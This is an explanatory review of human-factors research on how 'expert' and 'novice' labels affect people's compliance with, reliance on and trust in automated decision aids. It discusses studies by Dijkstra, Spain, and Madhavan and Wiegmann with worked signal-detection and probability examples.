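# Expert and novice labels for automated decision aids

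## What an expertise label is and how its effects are measured

An automated decision aid is a system that examines data and gives a diagnosis or recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision. Examples include software that marks suspicious shapes in airport X-ray images and software that reports probable tanks in radar pictures. Such aids make mistakes, so users have to judge how much weight to give their advice. Users often have to start judging before they have seen the aid work, from little more than its name, a description of who built it and its makers' claims about how well it performs.

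A pedigree label tells the user about an adviser's expertise or origin before use, and is unrelated to how accurate the adviser will be in the experiment. The word "pedigree" comes from human-factors psychology, the study of how people work with machines. It appears in the title of Madhavan (2005), *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, and the abstract of *Who's the real expert here?* explains it as perceived expertise.

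In the basic experiment, all participants do the same task with the same software, which errs at the same rate for everyone. Beforehand, one group reads that the software is an expert system, and the other reads that it is a novice-level one. If participants are assigned to the groups at random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the description. Researchers use this design to ask how far a claim of expertise raises people's initial willingness to follow advice, and whether it makes the aid's later errors more damaging to trust. Their results on the later errors disagree, partly because "more damaging" can mean several things.

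### What a label conveys

In Spain (2009), *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, a dissertation on military target detection, each label was a short description of a system's developer, database, algorithms and test results. Some participants read that CONTRAST DETECTOR came from a small technical college in the Midwest, had a limited database and used "relatively ineffective" algorithms. Others read that SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR came from the nation's top military research firm, had an extensive database and used "highly effective" algorithms. The descriptions also said that recent tests had found the first system below the standard for its field, and that the second system set that standard. Participants had to answer questions about their description correctly before they could start.

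These texts mix three kinds of information. The college and the research firm are facts about origin. The word SUPER conveys standing, as "expert" or "novice" would. The remarks about algorithms and test results are direct claims about performance, and they change what the experiment tests. Someone who ignores an aid's advice after reading that its algorithms are ineffective is acting on a report about accuracy. That report may be misleading, but believing it requires no assumption about experts. A college address or the word "novice" gives no error rate, so a participant who discounts the advice has had to infer low accuracy from the category. An experiment can therefore separate the effect of pedigree from the effect of stated accuracy only if its labels are limited to origin and standing.

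The distinction also affects how to read people's reactions to errors. Participants who were promised highly effective algorithms learn from the aid's errors that the promise was false, while those who know only that a leading firm built the aid are merely disappointed. Many label experiments do not separate the two cases. Spain describes a luggage-screening study by Merritt and Ilgen in which the instructions called the aid very accurate or inaccurate, and a warehouse study by Mayer in which the instructions described the aid's likely performance as high, low or standard.

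### Compliance and reliance

Suppose a screener checks 100 bags, 20 of which contain a weapon, using an aid that correctly classifies 80% of the bags with weapons and 80% of those without. The aid raises an alarm for 16 of the 20 bags with weapons and 16 of the 80 harmless bags. It raises no alarm for the other 68 bags, 4 of which contain a weapon.

Compliance is acting on the aid's signal that something is present, as when the alarm sounds and the screener stops the bag. Reliance is accepting its indication that nothing is present, as when the aid is silent and the screener lets the bag through. The same aid's alarms and silences deserve different amounts of confidence. Only half of the 32 alarms are right, compared with 64 of the 68 silences (94%). If the aid raised twice as many false alarms, only one alarm in three would be right, but 92% of its silences still would be. Misses instead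 make the silences less accurate, since every miss is a silence over a bag that held a weapon.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) that an ideal user's compliance would follow the share of alarms that are correct, and their reliance would follow the share of silences that are correct. Real users separate the two only in part. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students steer a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group's aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, while another's raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The misses appeared to lower only reliance, but the false alarms lowered both reliance and compliance. Even when no alarm was sounding, students with the alarm-prone aid steered worse than students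 with a perfect aid, which suggests that they no longer trusted the silence and were checking the gauge themselves. Each group had only about eight people.

Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with 60 students and a task modelled on luggage scanning, in which the "weapon" was a digit 3 in a blurred grid of numbers. Compliance with the aid's "threat" cues was the same whether 75% or 95% of its "no threat" cues were right. When only 75% of its "threat" cues were right, participants showed no reliance at all, although 90% of the "no threat" cues were correct. Participants learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly, so the explanation cannot simply be that false alarms are easier to notice. The kind of error therefore matters in label experiments. An expert-labelled aid that gives false alarms may lose both compliance and reliance, and a study that reports only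 overall agreement with the aid will not show which of them fell.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A screener who stops more bags after reading an expert label may have become better at finding weapons, or may only have become readier to say "present". Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates the two possibilities. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of armed bags that the screener stops, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless bags that the screener stops. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the methods of calculation. The two measures that matter here are

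sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d' means a better ability to tell targets from non-targets. A negative c means a bias towards answering "present", and a positive c means a bias towards answering "absent".

Suppose a screener working alone stops 80% of bags containing weapons and 20% of harmless bags. Then d' = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c = 0. When an aid raises an alarm, the same screener stops 91% of bags containing weapons and 37% of harmless bags, so d' = 1.34 − (−0.33) = 1.67, and c = −0.50. The screener is no better at telling the bags apart, but needs less evidence before saying "present" because of the alarm. As a result, the screener stops 11 more of every 100 bags containing weapons and 17 more of every 100 harmless bags.

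Wiczorek and colleagues measure compliance from this shift by subtracting the c after an alarm from the c without an aid. In the example, compliance is 0 − (−0.50) = 0.50. A value of zero would mean that the alarm made no difference. They calculate reliance as the c after a "no threat" cue minus the unaided c.

Cruder measures are common. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), counted every "target present" answer as compliance because their aid never missed a target. This count mixes compliance with response bias, since a person inclined to answer "present" scores high whatever the aid does. Their design also included unaided trials, which give some idea of that bias.

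### Trust from a category and trust from experience

Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the aid, and their answers may not match their behaviour. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Dependence, which is compliance and reliance taken together, is behaviour. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of automation.) Workload, lack of time and self-confidence all affect whether people act on their attitude. A screener may think highly of an expert-labelled aid but overrule it because the image looks clear, or distrust the aid but follow it because the image is blurred.

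The timing of a trust rating also affects what it measures. People report initial trust after reading the description and before seeing the aid perform, so it can reflect the label and their general outlook but not the aid's errors. A single rating at the end combines the label's effect with the effects of everything that happened since. Spain took both ratings and also asked participants after every aided trial whether they trusted the diagnosis, so changes in trust can be tracked.

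Lee and See describe three processes by which people come to trust an agent. In the analytic process, a person watches the agent perform and works out when it can be depended on. In the analogical process, the person assigns the agent to a category and trusts it as a member of that category, much as people trust an engineer they have never met because they trust the profession's training and regulation. The third process is affective: it is based on feelings and influences the other two. A pedigree label gives people a category to use in the analogical process. The label takes little effort to use and is available before the first trial. Lee and See warn, however, that category-based trust can be fragile, because the category gives assurance about normal operation and an abnormal event can remove that assurance.

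How easily experience can replace a first impression depends on the type of automation. Lee and See point out that people who switch off an automatic controller no longer see how it would have performed, so they have little chance to correct their distrust. A luggage screener, however, sees the aid's verdict on every bag and can compare it with the outcome even after deciding to ignore it. Screeners can therefore come to trust an aid labelled as a novice, or lose trust in one labelled as an expert, roughly as quickly as they receive feedback.

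People also bring general expectations to a machine, including the perfect automation schema, which is the expectation that it will perform without error. According to Spain, this schema makes a machine's errors easy to remember, so people underestimate its accuracy and stop using it. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* reports on a questionnaire that divides the schema into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the view that automation either works or does not. An expert label could plausibly raise expectations without changing all-or-none thinking.

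The evidence for the schema is mixed, as Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*. The schema alone also doesn't predict that errors will reduce trust more in an expert-labelled aid than in a novice-labelled one, since both are machines. That prediction requires assuming that people don't expect perfection from an aid labelled "novice".

### Three meanings of "more damaging"

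The claim that errors do more damage to an expert-labelled aid can mean three things. The first is a larger drop, where compliance or trust falls further for the expert-labelled aid than for the novice-labelled one. The second is a crossover, where compliance or trust starts higher for the expert-labelled aid but ends lower. The third is that people end up depending on the expert-labelled aid less than its accuracy warrants.

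The invented figures below show how these can differ. They give the number of alarms per 100 that people comply with in the first and last parts of a session. The example assumes that both groups would do best by complying with 75 alarms per 100 and overruling the rest based on the image.

| Outcome | Expert-labelled aid, first to last | Novice-labelled aid, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Larger drop only | 95 to 82 | 80 to 78 |
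| Larger drop and crossover | 95 to 76 | 80 to 78 |
| Larger drop, crossover and too little compliance | 95 to 65 | 80 to 78 |

In the top row, compliance falls by 13 for the expert-labelled aid and by only 2 for the novice-labelled aid. People still comply with the expert-labelled aid more often than with the novice-labelled one, and more often than they should. The errors have moved their compliance closer to the right level, so "damage" is a poor word for the drop.

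Ordinary learning would also produce a larger drop in compliance with the expert-labelled aid. If the label raises compliance at the start and both groups then discover the same accuracy, their compliance will converge, and the group that began higher must fall further, even without any special harshness towards experts. A crossover is harder to explain by learning alone, because two groups that converge on the same level have no reason to pass each other. Spain reports such a reversal in Madhavan and Wiegmann's luggage-screening study, where participants ended by complying more with the novice-labelled aid, so that result bears more directly on the question of harshness than a difference that fades.

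Judging whether people depend on an aid too little requires an outside standard, and the right standard is not always obvious. Spain suggests that dependence should ideally match the aid's accuracy, and Lee and See similarly describe calibration as the correspondence between trust and capability. But matching the rate of compliance to the aid's accuracy can be the wrong policy. If 75% of alarms are right, the image is unreadable and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the screener does best by complying with every alarm. A stricter test compares people's performance with the aid to what they could achieve by using it well. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with a 93% reliable aid to the predictions of seven statistical models of joint decision-making.

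Wiczorek and colleagues used a simpler benchmark, the performance of the cue alone. In the conditions with the better aids, the cue would have reached a d' of 3.03 by itself. Participants who had both the cue and the image reached 2.05 in their first aided block and 2.39 in their second. They gave the aid too little weight even though the experiment did not vary how expert the aid was said to be. Underuse of an expert-labelled aid is therefore weak evidence against the label unless people underuse the same aid less when it is described differently.

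## Early studies of advice from "expert systems"

An expert system was a computer program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Developers questioned specialists and wrote their answers as rules, often in the form "if these conditions hold, then draw this conclusion". They then added a procedure that applied the rules to each new case. By the end of the 1980s, XCON was configuring VAX computers for their manufacturer, Digital, and ONCOCIN was helping doctors choose chemotherapy treatments. Typically, the program asked the user for the facts and proposed a solution. The user could sometimes ask for a justification before accepting or overriding the solution.

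Developers used "expert" to describe the source of a program's rules and the program's goal, which was to reach the conclusion a human expert would reach on a comparable problem. They still had to test whether the finished program met that goal. Users who had not seen the test results could easily take the word as a claim about quality. The name "expert system" was therefore itself a pedigree label, applied to bad programs as well as good ones.

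Computable's *Kennissysteem ondersteunt maar vervangt niet* (1997), a Dutch trade-press interview with the Amsterdam professor B. J. Wielinga, reports that people had at first often spoken of "expert systems" but by then preferred "knowledge systems". The newer name is more modest, since a program can hold knowledge without having an expert's judgement. Psychological experiments from those years still used the older term.

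### Wrong advice on three law cases

The best-known of these experiments tested whether people would follow an expert system's wrong advice when they also had the right answer. *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) reported results for 71 participants. According to Spain, each participant read three law cases and decided on a sentence for each suspect, given an attorney's notes and the advice of a computer system that analysed the facts and recommended a sentence. The attorney's notes were always correct and the computer's advice was always wrong, but the participants did not know this.

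Sentencing advice does not signal that something is present or absent, so compliance and reliance cannot be separated here, and the measure is agreement. Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the computer every time and 35 disagreed at least once.

Later authors often describe the result with a single percentage. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, give the rate of agreement with the wrong advice as 79%. This could be the share of decisions, but not the share of participants who always agreed, which was 51%. If all 71 participants judged three cases, they made 213 decisions, and 79% of those is about 168. The 36 who always agreed account for 108 of these, which leaves about 60 for the other 35. Each of those 35 disagreed at least once, so together they could have agreed at most 70 times. The two percentages are therefore compatible only if at least 25 of the 35 disagreed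 just once and followed the computer in the other two cases.

As a rough baseline, if participants had chosen between the attorney and the computer by tossing a coin, they would have agreed with the computer in half their decisions, and about 9 of the 71 (one in eight) would have agreed with it all three times. Four times as many actually did. Participants strongly favored the computer, even though the attorney's notes were available throughout.

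### The elaboration likelihood model

Dijkstra's doctoral thesis at Groningen, *On the use of the computerised decision aids* (1998), investigated the expert system as a "persuasive communicator". He explained the law-case results using a theory of how messages persuade people.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed this theory, the elaboration likelihood model, in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. The model describes two routes by which advice can persuade someone. People on the central route judge the arguments on their merits, while those on the peripheral route rely on surface cues such as the adviser's presumed expertise. According to Spain's summary, people take the central route when they are highly motivated and confident that they can analyse the advice. People with less motivation tend to take the peripheral route.

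A participant on the central route would read the computer's reasons, compare them with the facts and the attorney's notes, and have a good chance of noticing that the recommended sentence did not fit. A participant on the peripheral route might reason only that an expert system recommended the sentence, so it was probably right. Both might end up agreeing with the computer, but the second would have agreed with almost any sentence it recommended.

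Researchers can often tell the routes apart by varying the quality of the arguments, which plays an important role in the model (*Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments*, 2002). If people are thinking about the content, a strong argument should persuade them much more than a weak one. If they are relying on cues, argument strength should matter less and the source's identity should matter more.

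In Dijkstra's study, participants who always agreed with the computer reported less mental effort than those who disagreed at least once, scored lower on questions about what they had read, and judged the cases to be easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

The recall scores are the most persuasive evidence here. People can misjudge their own effort, and someone who has just made three quick decisions may justify the speed by calling the cases easy. Poor recall of the material is harder to explain if the participant studied it carefully and came to agree with the computer on the merits.

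But Dijkstra compared groups defined by the participants' own answers, so cause and effect could run in either direction. Noticing that the attorney and the computer disagreed may have made participants think harder to resolve the conflict, which probably helped them remember the details. Some participants may also have had little interest in the task and taken whatever answer required the least work, in which case they might have accepted a recommendation from any source. A firmer test would give a randomly chosen half of the participants a reason to read closely, such as having to defend their sentences afterwards, and see whether they agreed with the wrong advice less often.

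### Whether the expert label caused the agreement

Dijkstra found that people depended too much on a computer called an expert system. Spain reports that Dijkstra attributed this to the system's advertised expertise, which had led users to trust it more quickly. As Spain also points out, the experiment could not establish that explanation because it did not compare systems described as having different levels of expertise, so people might have depended on the computer just as much if it had been described as less expert. Spain notes that Madhavan and Wiegmann later made that comparison.

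Alternatively, participants may have trusted the system because it was a computer, regardless of the word "expert." *Credibility and Computing Technology*, an article in a computing magazine, describes a long-standing public regard for computers, which films and books often portrayed as infallible helpers. Participants may also have discounted the attorney's notes as partisan, since attorneys usually argue for one side, and turned to the computer for a neutral opinion.

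An earlier experiment gives some support to this last possibility. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) asked 84 people to judge advice that they believed came from either an expert system or a human adviser. Participants considered the expert systems more objective and rational, even though the arguments were the same. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the named source much better than the law-case study does.

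Participants in the earlier experiment also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written as production rules, the "if… then…" statements from which many of these programs were built. In the law-case study, the participants who always agreed with the advice had likewise found the cases easier. Dijkstra read their ratings as a sign of shallow thinking, but the source and format of the advice may themselves make a problem look simple, leaving people less reason to check the answer.

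Neither finding isolates the effect of the word "expert". An expert system differs from a human adviser both in being a machine and in being called an expert, and either difference could make it seem objective. The 1998 study also measured people's opinions of the advice and the problem, not whether they followed the advice.

The experiment by Amiot and colleagues shows that people may prefer a machine even when nobody describes it as an expert. They had 48 participants answer 20 questions about wilderness survival with help from either a chatbot called COCCO or a man called Hugo. An experimenter sent the messages for both, using the same script. Hugo's profile presented him as a researcher on the team, while COCCO's was blank apart from a badge marking it as a bot. Participants followed the chatbot's advice 64% of the time and Hugo's 31% of the time. Those who worked with Hugo also wrote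 longer messages, took longer to reply and gave reasons for their answers far more often.

This resembles the pattern in the law cases, where more agreement went with less thought, but here the experimenters assigned each participant an adviser. The shorter replies to COCCO may partly reflect manners, since people have less reason to explain themselves to a bot. The two advisers also behaved a little differently. COCCO replied in about 2 seconds and Hugo in about 12, and Hugo's wording varied more. Even so, participants followed the adviser with a professional identity less. Dijkstra's participants could have preferred the computer for similar reasons, whatever it was called.

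In *The Turing effect*, Lerch, Prietula and Kulik (1997) examined how people responded to advice attributed to expert systems and to human advisers of differing expertise. They treated agreement with the advice and confidence in it as separate outcomes. This distinction matters because people might agree equally with two advisers at first but, after a mistake, stop agreeing sooner with the one they had less confidence in.

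Comparing human experts with human novices shows how expertise affects advice from people. Applying the result to machines assumes that "novice" means the same thing for both, which may not be true. Most people have met someone who is still learning a job, but a "novice" computer program is an odd idea, and users may take it to mean an unfinished or cheap product.

### The limits of advice that is always wrong

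Dijkstra's design also makes it hard to say how unreasonable the participants were. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a probability analysis that dates from 1989, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) argued that following an adviser every time can be a sensible policy. They concluded that an aid's usefulness depends heavily on whether users can recognise when the aid, or their own unaided judgement, is likely to be wrong. Users without that ability do better with a fixed policy than by considering the advice and accepting it only some of the time.

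A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let a be the aid's accuracy and u the user's accuracy when working alone. Suppose that the user follows the aid in a proportion p of cases, and that the choice of cases has nothing to do with who is right. The user's overall accuracy is then

pa + (1 − p)u

which always lies between a and u. If the aid is right 80% of the time and the user 70%, following the aid in half the cases gives 75%, and following it in every case gives 80%. The user can beat 80% only by overruling the aid selectively. Suppose that each decision has two possible answers and that the user overrules the aid in 15 cases out of 100. If the aid was wrong in 10 of those cases and right in 5, the user gains 10 correct answers, loses 5 and finishes at 85%.

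Participants who believed that the computer was usually right, and who could not tell when it was wrong, had a reason to agree with it every time. Their mistake would be overestimating its accuracy, which an expert label might lead people to do. However, the attorney's notes contradicted the computer in all three cases, and the poor recall of participants who always agreed with it suggests that many of them made little use of the notes.

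An experiment can test whether people tell good advice from bad only if it includes both. In terms of signal detection theory, accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The law cases supply only a false-alarm rate, which is 0.79 if that figure is a share of decisions. If participants would also have accepted 79% of correct advice, their sensitivity was zero, and they could not tell correct advice from wrong. If they would have accepted 98%, their sensitivity was about 1.25, and they were detecting some of the errors despite a strong inclination to agree. Because the experiment included no correct advice, there is no way to know which was the case.

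The study provides even less evidence on whether errors reduce trust more when an aid is labelled an expert. *Credibility and Computing Technology* claims that erroneous information undermines trust in computers, "often forever". But an error can reduce trust only if the user notices it, and participants who hardly read the material would have noticed few. Three cases are also too few to show how trust changes over time. Testing both parts of the question requires expert and novice labels for the same machine, a mixture of right and wrong advice over many trials, and feedback after each trial.

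## The luggage-screening experiments of Madhavan and Wiegmann

Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann ran the comparison that Dijkstra's law cases lacked by describing an automated aid as an expert to some people and as a novice to others. They also included human advisers with the same two labels, and varied how often the advisers were right. The work began as Madhavan's 2005 dissertation at the University of Illinois, where Wiegmann chaired her committee. They published the journal version in *Human Factors* in 2007 as *Effects of information source, pedigree, and reliability on operator interaction with decision support systems*.

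Their experiments produced the first reported crossover. When the aid was right 70% of the time, participants at first complied more with the expert-labelled aid, but by the end they complied more with the novice-labelled one. This result comes second-hand from Spain, who gives the direction of the reversal but no compliance rates, group sizes or test statistics. Madhavan's abstract does not mention the reversal. Spain was well placed to describe the study because Madhavan sat on the committee that approved his dissertation, but his summary is not independent evidence.

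### Expectations before any experience

In Study 1, participants judged four advisers without having seen any of them work: a human expert, a human novice, an automated expert and an automated novice.

The judgements in Study 1, made before participants had worked with an adviser, showed a bias towards automation, though apparently not on every measure. Madhavan reports that two results from Study 2 were contrary to those of Study 1. After working with an adviser, participants' estimates of its reliability depended on the combination of source and label, and they always trusted automation more than humans. In Study 1, therefore, the labels had probably changed estimates of reliability by similar amounts for humans and automation, and participants had not always trusted automation more. The exception was probably among advisers labelled as experts, because Madhavan links the bias from Study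 1 to participants' later preference for novice automation over novice humans.

That preference suggests that "novice" is a milder criticism of a machine than of a person, perhaps because people generally believe that computers are accurate and extend that belief even to a novice program. If so, participants trusted the novice-labelled aid fairly highly from the start, and the expert-labelled aid had only a small advantage to lose.

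### The screening task

According to Spain, participants in Study 2 completed 200 trials of a simulated luggage-screening task. They had to stop bags that contained contraband, and an adviser gave a diagnosis to help them. The eight groups covered every combination of adviser type (human or automated), label (expert or novice) and reliability (70% or 90%).

Over 200 trials, a 70% reliable adviser makes 60 errors and a 90% reliable one makes 20. Participants would have seen errors early, since the less reliable adviser makes about six in the first 20 bags. They therefore had little time to judge the adviser by its label alone, and even the early results reflect some experience of its errors.

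*Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a later paper by Madhavan, describes such a task in more detail. Forty psychology students screened 400 X-ray images cluttered with toys, clothes and other everyday items. One image in five contained one of eight possible knives. Each image stayed on the screen for four seconds, and then the aid's diagnosis appeared as a text message. The student answered, and the computer reported whether the answer was correct, so the student could work out whether the aid had been right.

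The advice arrived after the students had searched the image, so they could compare it with their own impression but could not look again. This timing affects how people experience errors. A student who had plainly seen a knife would immediately recognise a "no knife" message as a mistake, but one who had seen nothing would not know whether an alarm was false until the feedback came.

Madhavan and Wiegmann presented their labels through descriptions of the advisers, and Spain cites them as a precedent for his own written descriptions. If their descriptions made claims about performance, as his did, the reaction to the aid's errors cannot be attributed to pedigree alone.

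### Humans and machines with the same label

Madhavan's abstract compares human and automated advisers with the same label. Participants depended more on the automated novice than on the human novice. The bias in favour of automation broke down when the automated expert made errors, and compliance and reliance dropped significantly relative to the human expert.

The crossover is a different comparison, between two machines with different labels, and neither result implies the other. The invented figures below show two ways the experiment could end, measured by how many of every 100 alarms participants complied with.

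| Possible ending | Expert human | Expert-labelled aid | Novice-labelled aid | Novice human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crossover | 80 | 70 | 65 | 55 |
| Crossover | 80 | 62 | 65 | 55 |

Both rows fit the abstract because the novice-labelled aid is ahead of the novice human and the expert-labelled aid has fallen behind the expert human. Yet in the first row, people comply more with the expert-labelled aid than with the novice-labelled one. The dissertation abstract alone therefore does not support the claim that errors count against an expert machine more than against a novice machine.

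The abstract does show that general intolerance of machine error is an incomplete explanation, because it should also have hurt the novice-labelled aid, which participants still preferred to the human novice. The label must have affected how the machine compared with the person. But a drop "relative to" human experts could mean either that participants were unusually hard on the expert machine or that they were unusually patient with the human expert, whose mistakes they might have blamed on a difficult bag.

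### The reported crossover

Spain says the label affected both compliance and reliance when the aid was 70% reliable, but he describes changes over the session only for compliance. Participants at first complied more with the expert-labelled aid, but this difference shrank as they learned how accurate the aid was, and then reversed. He does not say whether reliance also reversed, and he reports no comparable change in compliance for the 90% reliable aid.

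The crossover therefore rests on two of the eight groups. With only two groups involved, the number of people in each matters a great deal, because individuals differ widely in how readily they comply. In Spain's own target-detection task, the standard deviation of compliance rates was roughly 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

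n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true difference between the groups. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 0.2 and the groups truly differ by 10 percentage points at the end, each group needs about 64 people. A difference of 5 points would require about 256 people per group.

A small reversal is thus easy to miss, and a small study that finds one may exaggerate its size. A study can also find a reversal by chance. An analysis with source, label, reliability and stage of the session as factors can test 15 main effects and interactions on each measure. If none of those effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 54%. A reversal that the researchers predicted would be stronger evidence than one they found while exploring the data. Spain introduces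 the compliance result with "additional analyses", so it is unclear whether the researchers predicted it.

### Estimates of reliability and reported trust

Participants' estimates of the aids' reliability followed the same pattern as their compliance. Spain reports that they thought the expert-labelled aid was more reliable than the novice-labelled one when both were 90% reliable, but less reliable when both were 70% reliable. These estimates came from the same experiment as the compliance data, so they do not replicate the crossover, but they make it less likely that the crossover was an accident of one measure.

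This finding also differs from the one in Madhavan's abstract, though both can be true. She reports that source and label together influenced perceived reliability, meaning the label's effect differed between humans and machines. Spain reports an interaction between the label and actual reliability among the automated aids.

A simple model of learning shows what is surprising about the 70% result. Suppose that people treat their first impression as if it came from k earlier trials in which the aid was right a proportion r of the time. After n real trials with s correct diagnoses, their estimate of its reliability is

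(kr + s) / (k + n)

If k is 20 and people expect 90% accuracy from the expert-labelled aid and 60% from the novice-labelled one, their estimates after 200 trials with a 90% reliable aid (180 correct diagnoses) are 90% and 87%. The expert-labelled aid keeps a small advantage, as Spain reports. After 200 trials with a 70% reliable aid, the estimates are 72% and 69%, so the expert-labelled aid is still ahead, but Spain reports the opposite.

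Changing k does not help, because each estimate lies between the first impression and the observed accuracy of 70%. An aid that people expected to be more than 70% accurate therefore cannot end up rated below one that they expected to be less than 70% accurate. People must have done something other than average their expectations with their experience. They may have remembered the expert-labelled aid's errors better, or counted each one more heavily. Alternatively, they may have expected more than 70% from both aids and held on to their view of the novice-labelled one more firmly. The last possibility is consistent with the bias towards automation in Study 1.

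Reported trust followed neither pattern. Madhavan found that participants in Study 2 always trusted automation more than humans, even though their compliance with and reliance on the expert-labelled aid had dropped relative to the human expert. According to Spain, they also trusted expert advisers more than novice ones. If that was also true of the 70% reliable aids, participants ended the experiment trusting the expert-labelled machine more while thinking it less reliable and complying with it less.

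Spain may be describing trust averaged over all the groups, which would make the result less puzzling, because a clear advantage for the expert label at 90% reliability could hide a small disadvantage at 70%. Timing may also contribute, since Madhavan measured trust after the whole task, while compliance at the end reflects only the last bags. Either way, a researcher relying on the trust ratings alone would have concluded that the expert label kept its advantage.

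### Which errors did the damage

Spain attributes the reversal to a rapid breakdown of the perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine will perform without error. Participants, he says, seemed to forgive a novice's errors more readily than an expert's. He concludes that building signs of expertise into an aid raises expectations and makes it harder for people to match their trust to its actual accuracy.

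Madhavan's later description of the 2007 results is hard to reconcile with his account, because it presents the novice label as the source of the problem. She wrote that people using "novice" aids were probably more sensitive to "easy" errors, in which the aid missed a target that the person had easily detected. She attributed this to prematurely low expectations of newly developed technology, and suggested that it may have left their trust less well calibrated than that of people with "expert" aids.

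The two accounts may concern different kinds of error. Madhavan's easy errors are misses, which chiefly reduce reliance, while Spain's crossover is in compliance, which false alarms reduce. In the same experiment, participants could have come to distrust the novice-labelled aid's silences and the expert-labelled aid's alarms. Checking this would require measures of compliance and reliance for each label over the session, and a count of the misses on bags where the weapon was obvious.

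Spain describes a 2006 study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which an aid's errors damaged trust more when people found the task easy than when they found it hard. Someone who sees the aid fail at a task they can do themselves has good reason to doubt its competence. But this applies whatever the aid's label, so explaining a difference between labels requires a further assumption about expectations. Madhavan assumes that people who expect little of an aid treat an obvious miss as confirmation, while Spain assumes that people who expect a lot treat any error as a violation of their expectations. Both assumptions are plausible, and they predict opposite effects.

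Madhavan and Wiegmann also compared trust in people and machines in a review of earlier research, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). Their experiments provide an example of a similarity and a difference. By Spain's account, participants trusted experts more than novices, as people generally do with human advisers. After errors, however, participants lost more trust in the machine expert than in the human one.

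### The effect of having any description

If compliance differs between the expert and novice labels, the expert label may have raised it or the novice label may have lowered it. Finding out which requires a third group that uses the aid without a description, and Spain mentions no such group in the 2007 study.

In the experiment with 40 students, Madhavan gave one group no details about the aid. The other group read about its development and functions, in a text based on the description from the 2007 study, and learned that it was a new system whose credibility was not yet established. Each student worked with the aid at 70% reliability for half the session and at 90% for the other half.

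The students who had read the unflattering description trusted the aid more, with an average score of 6.90 against 5.59 for those told nothing. They also complied with 62% of its alarms, compared with 55%. Madhavan treats the difference in compliance as significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above the 0.05 threshold she set for the study. The evidence for an effect on reliance is stronger, but only when the aid was 70% reliable, where informed students accepted 74% of its "no knife" diagnoses and uninformed students accepted 63%. At 90% reliability, the description made no significant difference.

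Madhavan suggests that knowing about the system gave people a greater sense of understanding and control. Whatever the reason, describing an aid as inexperienced can be better for it than giving no description. The novice-labelled aid in the 2007 study may have benefited in the same way, which would make the label less of a disadvantage than it sounds.

The reliance result also resembles the earlier study in that the description mattered when the aid was 70% reliable. Madhavan's explanation is that the accuracy of the 90% reliable aid probably made up for missing information about its credibility. Users have little reason to think about where an aid came from if it is nearly always right, but when it often makes errors, they have more to interpret and may return to what they read at the start.

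### The users, the bags and the costs of error

Whether the fall in compliance was harmful depends on how many bags contained a knife. In Madhavan's later task, one in five did. If a 70% reliable aid errs equally often on bags with and without knives, then in a block of 200 bags it raises 76 alarms, of which 28 (37%) are correct, and gives 124 "no knife" diagnoses, of which 112 (90%) are correct. Madhavan's students complied with 57% of the less reliable aid's alarms, so on these assumptions they complied with far more alarms than were correct.

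A screener who has only the alarm to go on and follows it catches 28 knives and stops 48 harmless bags. That is worthwhile only if missing a knife is at least 48/28, or about 1.7, times as bad as stopping a harmless bag. In an experiment that counts both mistakes equally, the screener would do better to ignore the alarm and pass every bag, which would give 80% correct answers, more than the aid achieves. At an airport, where a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search, the screener should follow the alarm every time.

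If the 2007 task had a similar share of dangerous bags and weighted both kinds of mistake equally, participants who stopped complying with the expert-labelled aid may have been using it better than those who kept complying with the novice-labelled one. The crossover would still be real, but it would indicate faster learning rather than damage.

This defence of the participants has limits. They also had the X-ray image, and the best policy was to combine it with the advice. Madhavan cites the 2007 study as showing that users lose trust after easy errors even when the aid is more accurate overall than an unaided person. Users who then rejected all its advice would get fewer answers right. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, however, found that participants were more accurate without an 85% reliable aid than with it, and the researchers regarded their limited dependence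 on it as functional. Judging any particular level of compliance therefore requires knowing how accurate participants are without the aid.

Mistakes in the laboratory also have small consequences. Spain makes this point about his own experiment, in which participants won or lost one point for each decision. He thought the small penalty for a wrong answer might have led them to follow the aid's advice even when they distrusted it. Simulated luggage screening has the same weakness, since missing a weapon endangers no one. With real consequences, people might comply with an alarm from an aid they no longer believed, and the label would then affect their behavior less.

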